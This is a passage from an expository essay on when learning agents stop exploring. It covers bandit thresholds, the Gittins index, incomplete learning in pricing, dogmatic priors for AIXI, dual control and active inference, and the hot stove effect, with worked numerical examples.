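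Kuhn breaks this tie with a curved utility function. If utility is the square root of total winnings in thousands of dollars, the sign is worth 1 and the gamble is worth 0.5 × √2 = 0.71, so the player goes to the sign. Da Costa and colleagues object to adjusting payoffs ad hoc to produce exploration, but economists have used curved utility functions to represent attitudes to risk since the eighteenth century. However, the example shows caution more than curiosity. In this maze, the player would learn as much by entering an arm as by reading the sign, and chooses the sign because it makes the winnings more certain.

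Kuhn also gives a case where expected utility theory can favour one of two options that active inference treats as equal. A paraglider can try a mountain 1 km high with a 60% chance of reaching the top, or one 1.5 km high with a 40% chance, and otherwise ends up in a chasm. Both options have an average height of 0.6 km and are equally unpredictable, so an active inference agent with preferences based on height is indifferent. A risk-averse paraglider chooses the lower mountain, and a risk-loving one chooses the higher. An active inference agent could make the same choices if its preferences reflected the utility of each height instead of the height. Kuhn doubts that active inference can easily allow such personal utility functions, because its supporters derive behaviour from physics and not from subjective tastes.

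To compare the theories more formally, he limits how much an expected utility agent can deliberate, measured as the KL divergence, in nats, between its beliefs before and after deliberating. He then takes the solution to this problem as the agent's preferred distribution and assumes that this distribution doesn't depend on the action chosen. When the agent can see the state directly, its objective is the same as in active inference. When the state is hidden, both objectives contain the same information gain, but the limited agent's has no penalty for ambiguity. So of the three equally preferred places described earlier, the limited agent would rank the coin flip and the sign equally, while an agent that minimised expected free energy would choose the sign.

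## When does even a far-sighted agent stop learning?

For an agent that plans for how its beliefs will change, whether learning is worthwhile depends on how patient the agent is, what it believes at the start and whether it can recover from a bad result.

### When one trial is worthwhile

Suppose a safe option pays *s* in every round. An unknown option either pays 1 in every round, with probability *p*, or pays 0 in every round, and a single trial reveals which. With a discount factor of γ, receiving *s* for ever is worth *s*/(1 − γ).

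If the trial succeeds, the agent collects 1 for ever. If it fails, the agent gets nothing for one round and then goes back to the safe option. Trying is therefore worthwhile when

$$\frac{p}{1-\gamma} + (1-p)\,\frac{\gamma s}{1-\gamma} \ge \frac{s}{1-\gamma}$$

Solving for *p* gives the threshold

$$p \ge \frac{s(1-\gamma)}{1-\gamma s}$$

With *s* = 0.5, an agent that cares only about the present round (γ = 0) needs a 50% chance of success. At γ = 0.9 it needs 9.1%, and at γ = 0.99 about 1%. Patience lowers the threshold because the agent would benefit from a success for many rounds, while a failure would affect only one.

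The threshold stays above zero as long as γ is below 1. An agent with γ = 0.99 that gives the unknown option a 0.5% chance will decline to try it in this round and every later one, even though it has planned perfectly.

Now suppose that a failed trial is irreversible and the agent gets 0 for ever. Trying is then worth *p*/(1 − γ) and the safe option is worth *s*/(1 − γ), so the discount factor cancels and the threshold is *p* = *s*. However patient the agent is, it needs a 50% chance of success, because patience increases the lasting gain from success and the lasting loss from failure in the same proportion.

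Between these cases, a failure might be permanent with some probability *d*. The original formula still holds with γ(1 − *d*) in place of γ. The table gives the chance of success the agent needs when *s* = 0.5.

| Discount factor | Failure costs one round | 10% of failures are permanent | All failures are permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.091 | 0.160 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.098 | 0.5 |
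| 0.999 | 0.0010 | 0.092 | 0.5 |

Even a one in ten chance that a failure is permanent keeps the threshold above 0.09 for every discount factor. An agent that faces this risk and barely discounts the future is about as cautious as one that discounts by 10% a round but whose failures are never permanent.

### The Gittins index

With many unknown options, comparing every possible future is impractical. In the 1970s, John Gittins found a solution to the multi-armed bandit problem that lets the agent rate each option separately. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) retells a story in which a well-known researcher, asked how he would react to news of a solution, replies that it is not the kind of problem that can be solved.

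The rating, now known as the Gittins index, compares an uncertain option with a sure one. For a bandit arm, it is the sure payment per round that would leave the agent indifferent between taking that payment from now on and trying the arm first, with the freedom to switch to the payment later. In the example with one revealing trial, the index is

$$\frac{p}{1-\gamma(1-p)}$$

If *p* is 0.1, the index is 0.1 at γ = 0, 0.53 at γ = 0.9 and 0.92 at γ = 0.99. The trial round's expected payoff is always 0.1, and the rest of the index comes from what the agent can do after a success. If every failure were permanent, the agent would be indifferent between the trial and a sure payment of 0.1 at any discount factor.

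Scully and Terenin prove that a policy is optimal exactly when it always picks an option with the highest index. The theorem requires that the options are independent and that each one stays unchanged while the agent uses another. If these conditions fail, for example because the payoffs are correlated, picking the option with the highest index often still performs well but may not be optimal.

They illustrate the index with a search problem called Pandora's box. An agent has already opened a box containing 10 and can keep only one prize. It can pay 1 to open a box with a 50% chance of holding 14, or 1 to open a box with a 20% chance of holding 18. Each box is otherwise empty. If the agent can open only one more box, it should choose the one that may hold 14. If it can open both, it should start with the one that may hold 18, which has an index of 13 compared with 12 for the other. Opening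 that box first gives an average result of 11.4, compared with 11.3 for the reverse order.

The same indices determine when the agent stops. If the open box contained 14 instead of 10, both indices would be below 14 and the agent would take the 14. It would leave a box unexamined even though that box has a one in five chance of containing something better, because the expected improvement of 0.8 is less than the 1 deducted for looking.

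We can also use the index to see how much planning helps the bandit player who gave up on an arm that paid out 80% of the time after one failure, and went back to a safe arm that paid out 45% of the time. With γ = 0.9, the index of the unknown arm starts at 0.70 and falls to 0.50 after one failure. This is still above 0.45, so a far-sighted player tries the arm again. If that try also fails, the index falls to 0.38 and the player leaves for good. If we include longer unlucky sequences, a far-sighted player abandons the better arm between 5% and 6% of the time, compared with just under 25% for the player who ignores future learning.

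### Sellers who settle on the wrong price

Economists found the same result when they studied how a shop should set prices without knowing what customers will pay. In *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, Rothschild (1974) treated each possible price as an arm of a bandit. Every customer either buys or doesn't, so the shop learns about demand only at the price it is charging.

Rothschild asked whether a seller who follows the optimal policy is certain to learn the true demand eventually. Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010) explain in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* that the answer is generally no when the set of prices is finite and profits are discounted. A run of refusals at the best price can lead the seller to abandon it for good. Two sellers with the same initial beliefs and the same kind of customers can therefore end up charging different prices forever.

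In *Price dispersion and incomplete learning in the long run*, McLennan (1984) found that a seller may stop learning even when he can charge any price and so could experiment at little cost by changing the price slightly. The seller knows that one of two demand curves is correct, and the curves cross at one price. At that price a customer is as likely to buy under one curve as under the other, so neither a sale nor a refusal gives the seller any information.

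Harrison and colleagues give an example of such curves. The probability of a sale is 1.4 − 0.9 × price under the first curve and 0.8 − 0.3 × price under the second, so both give 50% at a price of 1. The best price is 0.78 if the first curve is correct and 1.33 if the second is. A seller who stays at 1 earns 0.50 per customer on average, compared with 0.54 at the best price under the first curve or 0.53 under the second.

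Experimenting near the crossing point sacrifices little profit but also teaches the seller little. At a price of 1.10, the chance of a sale is 41% under one curve and 47% under the other, and the seller would need hundreds of customers to tell the curves apart reliably. A seller who discounts the future may care little about extra profit that arrives so late. McLennan showed that, for some pairs of curves, even the optimal seller's prices have a positive probability of converging to the uninformative price.

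Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, studied a more general form of the problem and showed that the agent's beliefs always settle down in the long run, though not necessarily on the truth. Whether the optimal policy leads to complete learning depends on the problem. According to *Rationally Biased Learning* (2017), an agent that uses the Gittins index either experiments forever and learns the true probability, never experiments, or stops after a finite time and keeps the estimate it has by then.

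Brezzi and Lai (2000) extended Rothschild's result beyond two arms with a simple proof for discounted bandits in *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation*. The result depends on discounting. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) reports that Kelly proved in 1981 that the index rule leads to complete learning when the agent doesn't discount. The one-trial example is consistent with this, since its threshold falls towards zero as γ approaches 1.

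Even when incomplete learning is optimal, it may be only slightly better than complete learning. In *Optimal Learning with Endogenous Data*, Easley and Kiefer (1989) proved that for any margin, however small, some policy comes within that margin of the best expected result and still lets the agent learn everything its observations could reveal. Other policies equally close to optimal behave very differently in the long run.

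In the one-trial example with *s* = 0.5, γ = 0.9 and *p* = 0.05, the safe option is worth 5 and trying the unknown one immediately is worth 4.775, so the agent never tries it. If it waited 50 rounds before its trial, it would lose only about 0.001 in present value and would still find out the truth. A discounting agent can therefore remain ignorant for life to avoid a tiny loss in expected value.

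### Beliefs that the agent never tests

An agent's starting beliefs can stop exploration more completely than impatience can. The clearest results concern AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000 and that no computer could run exactly. AIXI gives a positive prior probability to every environment that a computer program could generate, updates by Bayes' rule and chooses the plan with the highest expected discounted reward. It takes account of everything it might later learn, so if it fails to explore, short-sighted planning can't be the reason.

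In 2010 Laurent Orseau proved that AIXI is not asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. An asymptotically optimal agent eventually does about as well as any agent could from its current position, whichever computable environment it is in. AIXI can fail to do this because it may stop exploring while a better course of action is still available.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) shows how even a far-sighted agent can stop learning, using a simplified Bayesian agent with a discount factor of 0.9. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown round and 1 from then on, or gives 0 forever. The agent initially assigns a 50% probability to the second action never giving a reward, 25% to it giving 1 from the beginning, and 25% to later starting times.

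An immediate trial is worthwhile because it raises the agent's expected reward from 0.5 to 0.5875 per round. But if the agent tries the action in round 100 and gets nothing, it becomes 99% sure that the action will never give a reward. Any further trial would then bring its expected reward below 0.46, so it stops trying the action. If the action became rewarding in round 200, the agent wouldn't notice. It knows that the world may change, but by then it thinks a change is too unlikely to justify giving up half a unit of reward to check.

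*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes a "dogmatic prior", a set of initial beliefs that can stop AIXI from exploring even once. The prior can be built around any rule of behaviour that a program could follow, such as "never leave this square". It gives a high probability to a world that is normal while the agent obeys the rule but that never gives any reward after the agent first breaks it.

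Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent gives this punishing world a probability of 10/11. Even if every other world gave the maximum reward after a deviation, the expected reward from deviating would be only 1/11, or about 0.09, per round. AIXI therefore obeys the rule as long as it expects more than 0.1 per round from obeying it. This is the irreversible version of the one-trial example, with *p* = 1/11, so more patience would not make the agent more willing to deviate.

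Evidence doesn't weaken the belief either. While the agent obeys, it observes the same things whether or not the punishing world is real, so Bayesian updating leaves the odds at 10 to 1. Only deviating could refute the belief, and the agent won't deviate while it holds that belief. The agent can therefore be locked in from the start, without an unlucky result like the one in the bandit example.

A dogmatic prior can keep AIXI on any bandit arm, or in any repeating loop, whose expected reward is above zero. It can also make AIXI predict only every third item of a binary sequence correctly, when random guessing would get half right. An agent that looked only one round ahead would avoid this second failure because it would ignore the threat of future punishment. Planning further ahead can therefore make an agent explore less if it believes exploring could cause a permanent loss.

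Leike and Hutter regard the priors they constructed as unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural one. They also argue more generally that a discounting agent has to start exploiting early, when it still relies heavily on its prior, and that it keeps the prior's biases if it then explores too little. The agent learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but not of those it avoids.

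They mention one important exception. The Bayes-optimal agent does eventually act optimally if it can observe the state directly, every state can be reached from every other, so that no mistake is permanent, and the agent looks further and further ahead as it gets older.

### Exploring until something goes wrong

If AIXI explores too little, one remedy is to require an agent to explore enough to be asymptotically optimal. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes Inq, an agent that meets this requirement when its planning horizon is bounded. Inq is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more from doing so.

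Cohen and colleagues proved that if an agent is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, then in a world where it could repeatedly find ways to destroy itself, it will with probability 1 end up either destroyed or incapacitated. "Incapacitated" means that it has lost the ability to bring about its own destruction, which for a capable agent in the real world would mean losing many other abilities too.

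The proof starts from the fact that the agent can never safely rule out a course of action. Suppose it has tried one a thousand times without benefit. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen, but gives the maximum reward for ever after the next attempt. An agent that must eventually do well in every computable environment has to allow for this one, so it has to try again. The same argument applies after each failure, so the agent repeats every course of action without limit, provided that the opportunity keeps coming up.

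One of those courses of action may be dangerous. If each attempt has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 100 attempts and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of surviving 1,000. With unlimited attempts, destruction is certain unless the opportunity disappears.

The theorem assumes that no course of action in the real environment gives almost the maximum reward forever, because an agent that found one could stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues add that the known asymptotically optimal agents, including Inq, try everything even without this assumption. They also prove a slightly weaker result for agents that approach the best attainable reward only on average over time, which is that such agents meet any danger that remains regularly within their reach.

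Asymptotic optimality compares an agent only with the best that is still possible from its current position. An agent in an inescapable trap counts as optimal, because no agent could do better from there. Leike and Hutter had raised the same objection. They noted that BayesExp, an earlier agent designed to explore enough, must take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

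One of the paper's three authors recalls wondering as a child whether jumping from a great enough height would let him fly. He never tried it, so he never found out, although he worried that he might be missing a huge benefit. In terms of the one-trial example, *p* was tiny, *s* was an ordinary life and failure would have been permanent. Cohen and colleagues similarly say that AIXI's decision to stop exploring when the risk is too great "seems like reasonable behavior".

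### When stopping is a defect

An agent can stop learning, and even settle on a worse option, without having chosen badly. Rothschild's seller can follow the best policy given its beliefs and still end up with the wrong price. Someone who knows the true demand can see the lost profit, but the seller could have avoided the risk of settling on the wrong price only by experimenting more, which it expected to cost more than it would gain.

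The agent makes a mistake by its own standards if it believes a trial is above the threshold but skips the trial. An agent with fixed plans can make this mistake. With *s* = 0.5, γ = 0.99 and a 10% chance of success, it stays with the safe option, which is worth 50, although a trial with the freedom to switch back would be worth about 54.6.

Refusing to deviate is the best choice under a dogmatic agent's beliefs, so any criticism has to be of its prior. Such criticism is hard to justify, because an agent with a dogmatic prior behaves in the same way as one that has correctly recognised a deadly trap. As long as neither deviates, their observations can't show which of them is right.

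An agent that has stopped exploring could still learn from someone else's actions. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which never explores by itself but sometimes lets a mentor, possibly a human, choose its actions. It is more likely to do this when it expects to learn more. If the mentor safely did something that Mentee had believed to be fatal, Mentee could drop that belief without trying the action itself. Cohen and colleagues prove that Mentee eventually performs at least as well as its mentor and that the probability that it hands over control falls to zero. The proof requires a limit on how far ahead Mentee looks, and safety depends on the mentor avoiding the traps. Mentee also isn't guaranteed to find a better option that the mentor would never try.

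## When does a short-sighted agent learn enough anyway?

An agent that never explores on purpose can still find the best option if its ordinary choices produce the data it needs. Computer scientists call an agent greedy if it takes whatever looks best on each turn, without considering what it might learn. Greedy agents fail badly on some problems but match the best agents on others.

### Arms that reveal something about each other

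The bandit agent that abandoned a good arm after one failure could learn nothing about that arm by pulling the other one. But an agent often knows how its options are related, so it may learn about one by trying another. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, study agents that have a list *F* of possible reward functions. Each function gives an average payoff for every arm, and one of them, *f\**, is true. The agent starts with some data that it didn't choose. On each turn, it finds the function that best fits all its data and pulls the arm with the highest average payoff under that function.

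They call a problem self-identifiable if knowing the exact average payoff of any inferior arm is enough to tell that the arm is inferior. In symbols, for every inferior arm *a* and every function *f* in *F*,

$$f(a)=f^*(a)\;\Rightarrow\; f(a)<\max_{a'} f(a')$$

Slivkins and colleagues prove that, for finite lists, the greedy agent's regret grows only logarithmically with the number of turns if this condition holds, whatever data the agent starts with. They also prove that if the condition doesn't hold, there are starting data for which expected regret grows in proportion to the number of turns.

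Two arms meet the condition if their payout rates add up to a known total. Suppose the arms pay out 80% and 50% of the time, and the agent knows that the rates add up to 130%. If it keeps pulling the worse arm, it learns that this arm pays out 50% of the time, and can work out that the other pays out 80% without trying it.

The same reasoning proves that the condition is sufficient. If the agent keeps pulling an inferior arm, the arm's observed average approaches its true payoff. Any function with the wrong payoff for that arm eventually fits the data worse than *f\** does, so the best-fitting function must have the right payoff for it. By the condition, the inferior arm is not the best arm under that function, so the agent stops pulling it.

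If the condition fails, the list contains what Slivkins and colleagues call a decoy, a false function that gives the correct payoff for its own best arm, although that arm is actually inferior. Suppose the agent starts with one result from each arm. There is a chance that the results from the other arms are close to the decoy's predictions, and that the average for the decoy's best arm then always stays close to its true value. If so, the agent adopts the decoy, keeps pulling its best arm and gets the payoffs it expected, so it never has a reason to switch. This may be very unlikely, because the lower bound that Slivkins and colleagues prove on its probability shrinks exponentially with the number of arms.

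Decoys can exist even when the arms are closely related. Suppose an agent sets two switches, and the payoff is the sum of their effects. The first switch adds 0.6 when on and subtracts 0.6 when off. The second adds 0.2 when on and subtracts 0.2 when off. Under the decoy, the first switch adds 0.3 when on and subtracts 0.3 when off, and the second subtracts 0.1 when on and adds 0.1 when off.

| First switch | Second switch | True average payoff | Payoff under the decoy |
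|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| On | Off | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Off | On | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Off | Off | −0.8 | −0.2 |

If the agent believes the decoy, it leaves the first switch on and the second off. It gets 0.4 on average, as it expected, and never finds out that turning on the second switch would double its payoff. This problem is a linear bandit, one of the most widely studied kinds of bandit. Slivkins and colleagues show that almost every problem in a broad class of linear bandits has a decoy. The same is true when the agent knows only that similar arms have similar payoffs.

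Self-identifiable problems are easy because any algorithm succeeds on them if it stops pulling an arm once it is confident of the arm's payoff and can tell that the arm is inferior. An agent that minimises expected loss does not always do even this.

### A price that is best under neither demand curve

The greedy agent in this theorem acts on the single function that fits best. An agent that minimises expected loss averages over all the functions it thinks possible, and the action with the lowest average loss may not be the best under any of them.

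The two demand curves from Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, which cross at a price of 1, show how this can stop a short-sighted seller from learning. If the seller believes with probability *q* that the first curve is correct, the price with the highest expected profit from the next customer is

$$\text{price}=\frac{0.8+0.6q}{0.6+1.2q}$$

This price is 1 when *q* = 1/3. Customers' decisions at that price provide no information, so neither the belief nor the price changes.

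A seller who starts with a different belief can also end up with *q* near 1/3. If *q* is 0.2, the first price is about 1.10, and the seller learns a little from each customer's decision. As *q* approaches 1/3, the price approaches 1 and the seller learns less and less from each decision. With these curves, no single customer can move the belief past 1/3.

If the first curve is correct, the belief is therefore certain to rise towards 1/3 and the price to tend to 1, although the best price is 0.78. If the second curve is correct, the seller has an even chance of getting stuck. The odds on the false curve start at 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25, and on average they don't change from one customer to the next. They can only end at 0, when the seller has found the truth, or at 0.5, when *q* is 1/3. For the average to stay at 0.25, the two endings must be equally likely.

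This pricing problem is self-identifiable, because 1 is not the best price under either curve. A seller who always charged the best price for the likelier curve would charge 0.78 or 1.33. At 0.78, 70% of customers would buy under one curve and 57% under the other, so the seller would soon learn which was right. The seller who minimises expected loss settles on 1, a compromise from which it learns nothing. Even far-sighted sellers can stop learning, as Rothschild and McLennan showed, but a short-sighted one gives no weight to the information it is losing.

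The centre of the three-armed maze is a similar compromise when a shock is worse than food is good. A rat that only minimises expected risk and looks one move ahead stays there, although it knows that one of the arms would be better.

### When varied cases do the exploring

In a contextual bandit, the agent sees a description of each case before it chooses, as a doctor sees a patient's traits before picking a treatment. If there are two treatments, the one that looks worse on average may still look better for some patients. If so, a doctor who always picks the most promising treatment for each patient keeps getting data on both.

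Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, worked out when this is enough. In their basic model, the average result of a treatment is a weighted sum of the patient's traits, with separate unknown weights for each treatment. The doctor estimates the weights by regression and gives each patient the treatment with the best predicted result. The condition they need, covariate diversity, is that for some λ₀ above zero

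$$\lambda_{\min}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[XX^\top\,\mathbf{1}\{X^\top u\ge 0\}\big]\Big)\ge\lambda_0\quad\text{for every } u$$

where *X* is the list of a patient's traits and λₘᵢₙ is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix. We can read *u* as the difference between the two treatments' estimated weights. The patients with *X*ᵀ*u* ≥ 0 are then those for whom the first treatment looks at least as good as the second. The eigenvalue is above zero only if these patients differ enough for the doctor to estimate the weight of every trait. Because the condition covers every *u*, it holds however wrong the current estimates are.

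Suppose each patient has two traits, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. For every patient who seems to do better on the first treatment, there is an equally common patient with the opposite traits who seems to do better on the second. If the doctor breaks ties at random, each treatment goes to half the patients on average, even if the estimates are badly wrong.

Bastani and colleagues prove that with two treatments and covariate diversity, the regret of greedy choice grows logarithmically, the best rate any algorithm can achieve in this setting. The guarantee doesn't extend to three treatments. If the three treatments' estimated weights for a single trait are 1, −1 and 0, one of the first two looks best for every patient whose trait isn't zero, so the doctor stops using the third.

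The condition also fails if a treatment can have a baseline effect that is the same for everyone, represented in the model by a trait that equals 1 for every patient. A few bad early results can then make a treatment look worse for all patients, so the doctor abandons it, as in an ordinary bandit. This is a serious restriction because real treatments often differ in their baseline effects.

Greedy choice can work even without the guarantee. Bastani and colleagues cite a comparison by Bietti and colleagues on 524 public data sets, in which the greedy algorithm had lower regret than a wide range of bandit algorithms on more than 400 of them. They also propose an algorithm, Greedy-First, which starts greedy, tests whether its estimates are improving as fast as they should, and explores only if they aren't.

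In *A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm for the Linear Contextual Bandit*, Kannan, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) asked how little variety a greedy agent needs. They let an adversary choose the description of every option, then added a little random noise to each. If the same weights apply to all options, the agent needs no starting data. Its regret then grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so after a hundred times as many rounds, its average regret per round is about a tenth of what it was.

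If each option has its own weights, the agent also needs some initial observations of every option, though the number needed doesn't depend on how many rounds follow. Kannan and colleagues show that without these observations, there are simple problems in which, with constant probability, regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Noise in the descriptions ensures that an option's data are informative, but the agent may still never choose that option.

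Kannan and colleagues were interested in decisions about people. A lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, and a doctor who explores gives one patient a treatment that looks worse in order to help later patients. If varied cases make exploration unnecessary, this ethical problem disappears. *Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (2020) adds that when cases vary in this way, the greedy algorithm nearly matches the best regret rate any algorithm could achieve on the same problem.

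But variety alone is not enough. Slivkins and colleagues find that greedy choice fails on almost all contextual problems in which the agent knows only that similar cases and arms have similar payoffs. The agent then learns little from one kind of patient about very different patients, whereas in the linear model every patient provides evidence about weights that apply to everyone.

A minimum-revenue rule can also make a greedy agent try every arm. *Multi-Armed Bandits with Minimum Aggregated Revenue Constraints* (2025) examines agents that must earn a minimum revenue from each arm. With a single context, the rule forces the agent to keep pulling every arm, so it eventually learns their payoffs. With two contexts, it may not learn them. In the paper's example, each of two arms earns 2 in one context and 1 in the other. The agent may pull each arm only in the context where it earns 1, still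 satisfy the rule and never discover the mistake.

In *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026), the agent incurs a KL-divergence penalty for departing from a reference policy that chooses at random. If the penalty is strong, the agent acts randomly enough to learn without a bonus for exploring. As the penalty weakens, the agent concentrates on the options that look best, and a bonus becomes more useful.

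### Caution that reduces learning

Control engineers met the same problem when designing controllers for machines whose response they didn't know exactly. Suppose a controller should bring a reading *y* to zero. Its action *u* changes the reading to *y* + *bu*, but *b*, the strength of the action's effect, is uncertain. The controller's belief about *b* has mean *m* and variance *v*.

If the loss is the square of the new reading, the expected loss is

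$$\mathbb{E}[(y+bu)^2]=y^2+2myu+(m^2+v)u^2$$

Setting the derivative with respect to *u* to zero gives the action with the lowest expected loss:

$$u=-\frac{my}{m^2+v}$$

The variance appears in the denominator, so the controller acts less strongly when it is less certain. The table gives the results when *y* and *m* are both 1. The last column is for a controller that ignores its uncertainty and always applies −1.

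| Variance of *b* | Cautious action | Expected loss | Expected loss of applying −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 4 |

When the variance is 4, applying −1 is worse than doing nothing, which has a loss of 1, so caution is the right choice if only the next step matters.

But a small action also reveals little about *b*. If the controller measures the new reading with noise of variance *r*, and its belief about *b* follows a normal distribution, the variance afterwards is given by

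$$\frac{1}{v_{\text{after}}}=\frac{1}{v}+\frac{u^2}{r}$$

With *v* = 4 and *r* = 1, an action of −0.2 reduces the variance only to 3.45, while an action of −1 reduces it to 0.8.

If *b* also drifts, the controller can lose information faster than it gains it. Suppose drift adds 1 to the variance of the estimate of *b* after every step, while the estimate itself stays at 1 and outside disturbances return the reading to 1 before each action. A cautious controller that starts with a variance of 1 first applies −0.5. Its next five actions are −0.36, −0.29, −0.25, −0.22 and −0.20, by which time the variance has risen to about 4. The variance keeps growing and the actions shrink towards zero. A controller that always applied −1 would keep the variance at about 1.6.

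Hughes and Jacobs, Åström and Wittenmark, and other engineers call this the turn-off phenomenon. It does not always happen. If drift added only 0.5 per step in this example, the variance would level off at 3.3 and the action at −0.23. Control can also return after it has faded. If a disturbance pushed the reading to 10 while the variance was 4, the cautious action would be −2, large enough to cut the variance to 0.24.

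A large error doesn't help if the estimate of *b* is zero, because the cautious action is then zero for every reading. Suppose *b* is equally likely to be +1 or −1, like the steering of a vehicle that may be wired backwards. The short-sighted controller does nothing, so it learns nothing about *b* and continues to do nothing. If the sensor were exact, a push of 0.1 would reveal the sign of *b*. With the reading at 1, that push would raise the expected loss of the step only from 1 to 1.01, and the controller could then correct every later error completely.

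In 1960 the control theorist A. A. Feldbaum named the task of steering a system while probing it "dual control". Dynamic programming gives the best dual controller in principle, but the calculation is usually too hard to carry out (Corva, 2026, *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference*). Such a controller probes to improve its later control, like the closed-loop planner that reads the sign in the maze.

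### When actions don't affect what the agent learns

Because dual control is difficult, engineers looked for systems in which probing has no benefit. In 1974, Bar-Shalom and Tse said that an action has a dual effect if it changes both the system and the controller's future uncertainty. Without this effect, and with linear dynamics and a quadratic loss, the best controller can treat its estimate as if it were the truth. A short-sighted agent in such a system learns as much as any other agent would.

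Linear-Gaussian systems with known dynamics have this property. The next state is a linear function of the present state plus the action, each reading is a linear function of the state, and all the noise is normally distributed. With one hidden state that the sensor reads directly, the information gain of a reading is

$$\text{information gain}=\tfrac12\ln\Big(1+\frac{\Sigma}{R}\Big)$$

where Σ is the variance of the agent's belief just before the reading and *R* is the variance of the sensor's noise. The action shifts the state by a known amount and changes neither variance. If Σ is 2 and *R* is 1, the agent gains 0.55 nats whether it stays where it is or moves a long way.

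This rule fails in the cautious controller's problem because *b* is unknown. Uncertainty about *b* makes the result of an action uncertain, and more so for larger actions.

Koudahl, Kouw and de Vries (2021) proved in *On Epistemics in Expected Free Energy for Linear Gaussian State Space Models* that ambiguity is constant in linear-Gaussian systems. For an active inference agent in such a system, minimising expected free energy is therefore the same as minimising KL risk. In one test, actions that shifted the state by 1 and by 10 produced the same information gain. An agent can therefore have an information term in its objective and still choose exactly as it would without one.

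When an action multiplies the state instead of adding to it, the information gain depends on the action. Doubling the state, for example, also doubles the spread of the agent's belief about it. Constant ambiguity doesn't remove this effect, because KL risk includes a reward for unpredictable outcomes. Koudahl and colleagues therefore go too far when they extend the conclusion about actions that add to the state to those that multiply it, and state that their agents show no exploratory drive "under any circumstances".

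Suppose an agent prefers readings centred on zero with a variance of 10. It expects the state to be zero, with a variance of 1, and can either leave the state alone or double it. The system and the sensor each add noise with a variance of 1.

| Action | Variance of the reading | Expected loss (minus a constant) | Information gain | Expected free energy (minus the same constant) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
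| Leave the state alone | 3 | 0.15 | 0.55 | −0.40 |
| Double the state | 6 | 0.30 | 0.90 | −0.60 |

An agent that minimises expected loss leaves the state unchanged, while one that minimises expected free energy doubles it. The information term therefore changes the choice, but this isn't a very useful kind of exploration, because part of the information the agent gains is about a spread that it created itself.

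### Sensors that work better in some places

Many sensors are more accurate in some places than in others. A camera works poorly in the dark, and a radio signal becomes noisier with distance. Corva shows that this alone makes the information an agent gains depend on its action, even if everything else in the system is linear and Gaussian. In his example, the sensor's noise variance is 1 + *x*², where *x* is the agent's expected position. If the agent stays at zero, the variance is 1 and it gains 0.55 nats from the next reading. If it moves to 2, the variance rises to 5 and it gains only 0.17 nats.

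Corva also simulated two agents in a continuous version of the three-armed maze. Both minimised expected free energy and first headed for the arm they believed more likely to hold the reward, which also contained a cue. One agent, whose model allowed for the cue becoming clearer at close range, read the cue, learned that the reward was on the other side and crossed the maze. The other agent, whose model treated the cue's noise as constant, stayed in the wrong arm.

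The cue lay on the way to the favoured arm, so this run doesn't show that the first agent would detour for information. When Corva moved the cue elsewhere, its information was worth 1.72 nats to that agent, but the pull towards the expected reward was worth 4.49 nats and determined the first move. The agent looked only one step ahead, so it couldn't account for how the information would help later.

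In *Planning to avoid ambiguous states through Gaussian approximations to non-linear sensors*, Kouw (2024) had already found an effect related to the sensor's side of the problem, which Corva describes as unexplored. Kouw's robot estimated its position from its angle and distance to a sensor station, and its estimates became unreliable near the station. The robot took this into account when planning if it used a second-order approximation of the sensor's curved response, which made ambiguity vary from place to place. With a first-order approximation or the unscented transform, another common method, ambiguity was the same everywhere.

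The robot had to get from one side of the station to the other, and Kouw ran the experiment 100 times. The version with the second-order approximation and the ambiguity term took the widest detour and had the smoothest average path. Versions that lacked either feature lost track of the robot's position in some runs.

Neither result gives a short-sighted, risk-only agent a reason to seek information. If two positions are equally good but only one has a working sensor, the agent is indifferent between them, as the rat was between the sign and the centre.

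## Do people and trained artificial agents get stuck in the same way?

People also abandon options that disappoint them early, and they often never find out they were wrong. It is hard to tell whether they do this for the same reason as a risk-only agent, because an experimenter sees only their choices. The designer of a trained artificial agent at least knows what reward the training used.

### The hot stove effect

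Someone who has one bad meal at a restaurant may never go back, even if the food there is usually good. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which burns itself on a hot stove lid and won't sit on a cold one either. They argued that people and organisations can look risk-averse or resistant to change without having any such preference. Learners repeat what has worked, so they collect little evidence about options that at first looked worse than they are. This biases them especially against risky and novel options.

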